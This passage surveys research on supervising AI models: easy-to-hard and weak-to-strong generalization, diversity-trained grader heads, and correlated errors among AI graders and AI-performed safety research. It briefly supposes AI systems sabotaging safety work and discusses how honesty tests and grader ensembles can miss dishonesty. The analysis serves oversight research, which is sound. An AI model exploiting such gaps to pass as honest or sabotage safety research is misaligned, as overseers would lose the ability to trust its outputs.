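Experiments on *easy-to-hard generalization* test whether a language model trained on easy questions does well on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models that learned from easy questions often performed about as well on hard ones as models that learned from hard questions. They suggest that easy labels can even be the better choice, since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

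This is encouraging for the grader, but it doesn't show that a model has learned to judge whether an answer is correct rather than whether readers would accept it. Ordinary exam questions get harder mainly because they require more knowledge or more steps. If typical readers can recognize the right answer once they see it explained, the two rules rarely give different results, and a model that follows either one will score well. A test that separates them would need hard questions selected because their wrong answers persuade people.

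Later results on difficulty itself are also less favorable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. It found that generalization between difficulty levels was often limited, and that neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across the whole range. One possible reason for the difference from earlier results is that a question people find hard isn't always hard for a language model.

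*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, which contain mistakes. GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an extra loss term that let it confidently disagree with those labels. The results were much weaker for reward models. In this setup, the rule "answer as the weak model would" fits the labels better than the truth does, which favors the human simulator. The extra term helps the strong model disagree with the weak one, but training still produces a single hypothesis and doesn't show whether others would fit the labels.

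Daniels and colleagues would like to see ACE applied to easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization. No published experiment appears to have trained DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on either kind of task with a current language model. In Daniels and colleagues' tests, the largest language model only had to recognize tampering in simple stories, not judge answers to hard questions.

Such an experiment would need reliable labels that the developers could withhold. Two kinds of task that Bowkis and colleagues suggest for studying oversight would provide them. In one, an expert can easily judge the result but a non-expert can't. The other uses research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. Developers could train the heads on cases that non-experts judge correctly and use the expert verdicts or known solutions only to check the disputed cases.

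Bowkis and colleagues are cautious about relying on generalization. They give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design tests that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests miss some forms of dishonesty, the model can learn to predict their results perfectly and still miss those forms. The developers can't measure whether the skill transfers because they have no way to judge the harder task.

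### Errors that the hypotheses share

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that carry out safety research on their successors. They argue that this research could lead to badly overconfident conclusions even if no system is trying to sabotage it. In one of their examples, an AI system produces ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is safe. Together the papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but all ten might be wrong because they rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave.

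They expect such correlations to be stronger between AI systems than between human researchers, because copies of a model share their weights, training data and training process. Models trained against the same reward model also inherit its biases. An ensemble of graders built on one pretrained network has the same weakness. Suppose five graders each approve 10% of flawed proofs. If their errors were independent, all five would approve one flawed proof in 100,000. If a shared gap in pretraining makes them all miss a kind of flaw that appears in 5% of flawed proofs, all five would approve at least one flawed proof in 20.

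Training for disagreement can reduce shared errors when some head can represent the right answer, but it can't supply knowledge that the pretrained network lacks. Using models with different pretraining, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, addresses this limitation more directly, although models from different developers may still have learned from much of the same text.

Measuring how often pairs of graders agree may also miss a dependence among three or more of them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of research results can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. Similarly, DivDis would not penalize three heads that gave the verdict lists 1010, 1100 and 1001, where 1 means "right", because any two of these lists are independent. Yet the third head answers "right" exactly when the other two agree, so its verdicts add no information to theirs.
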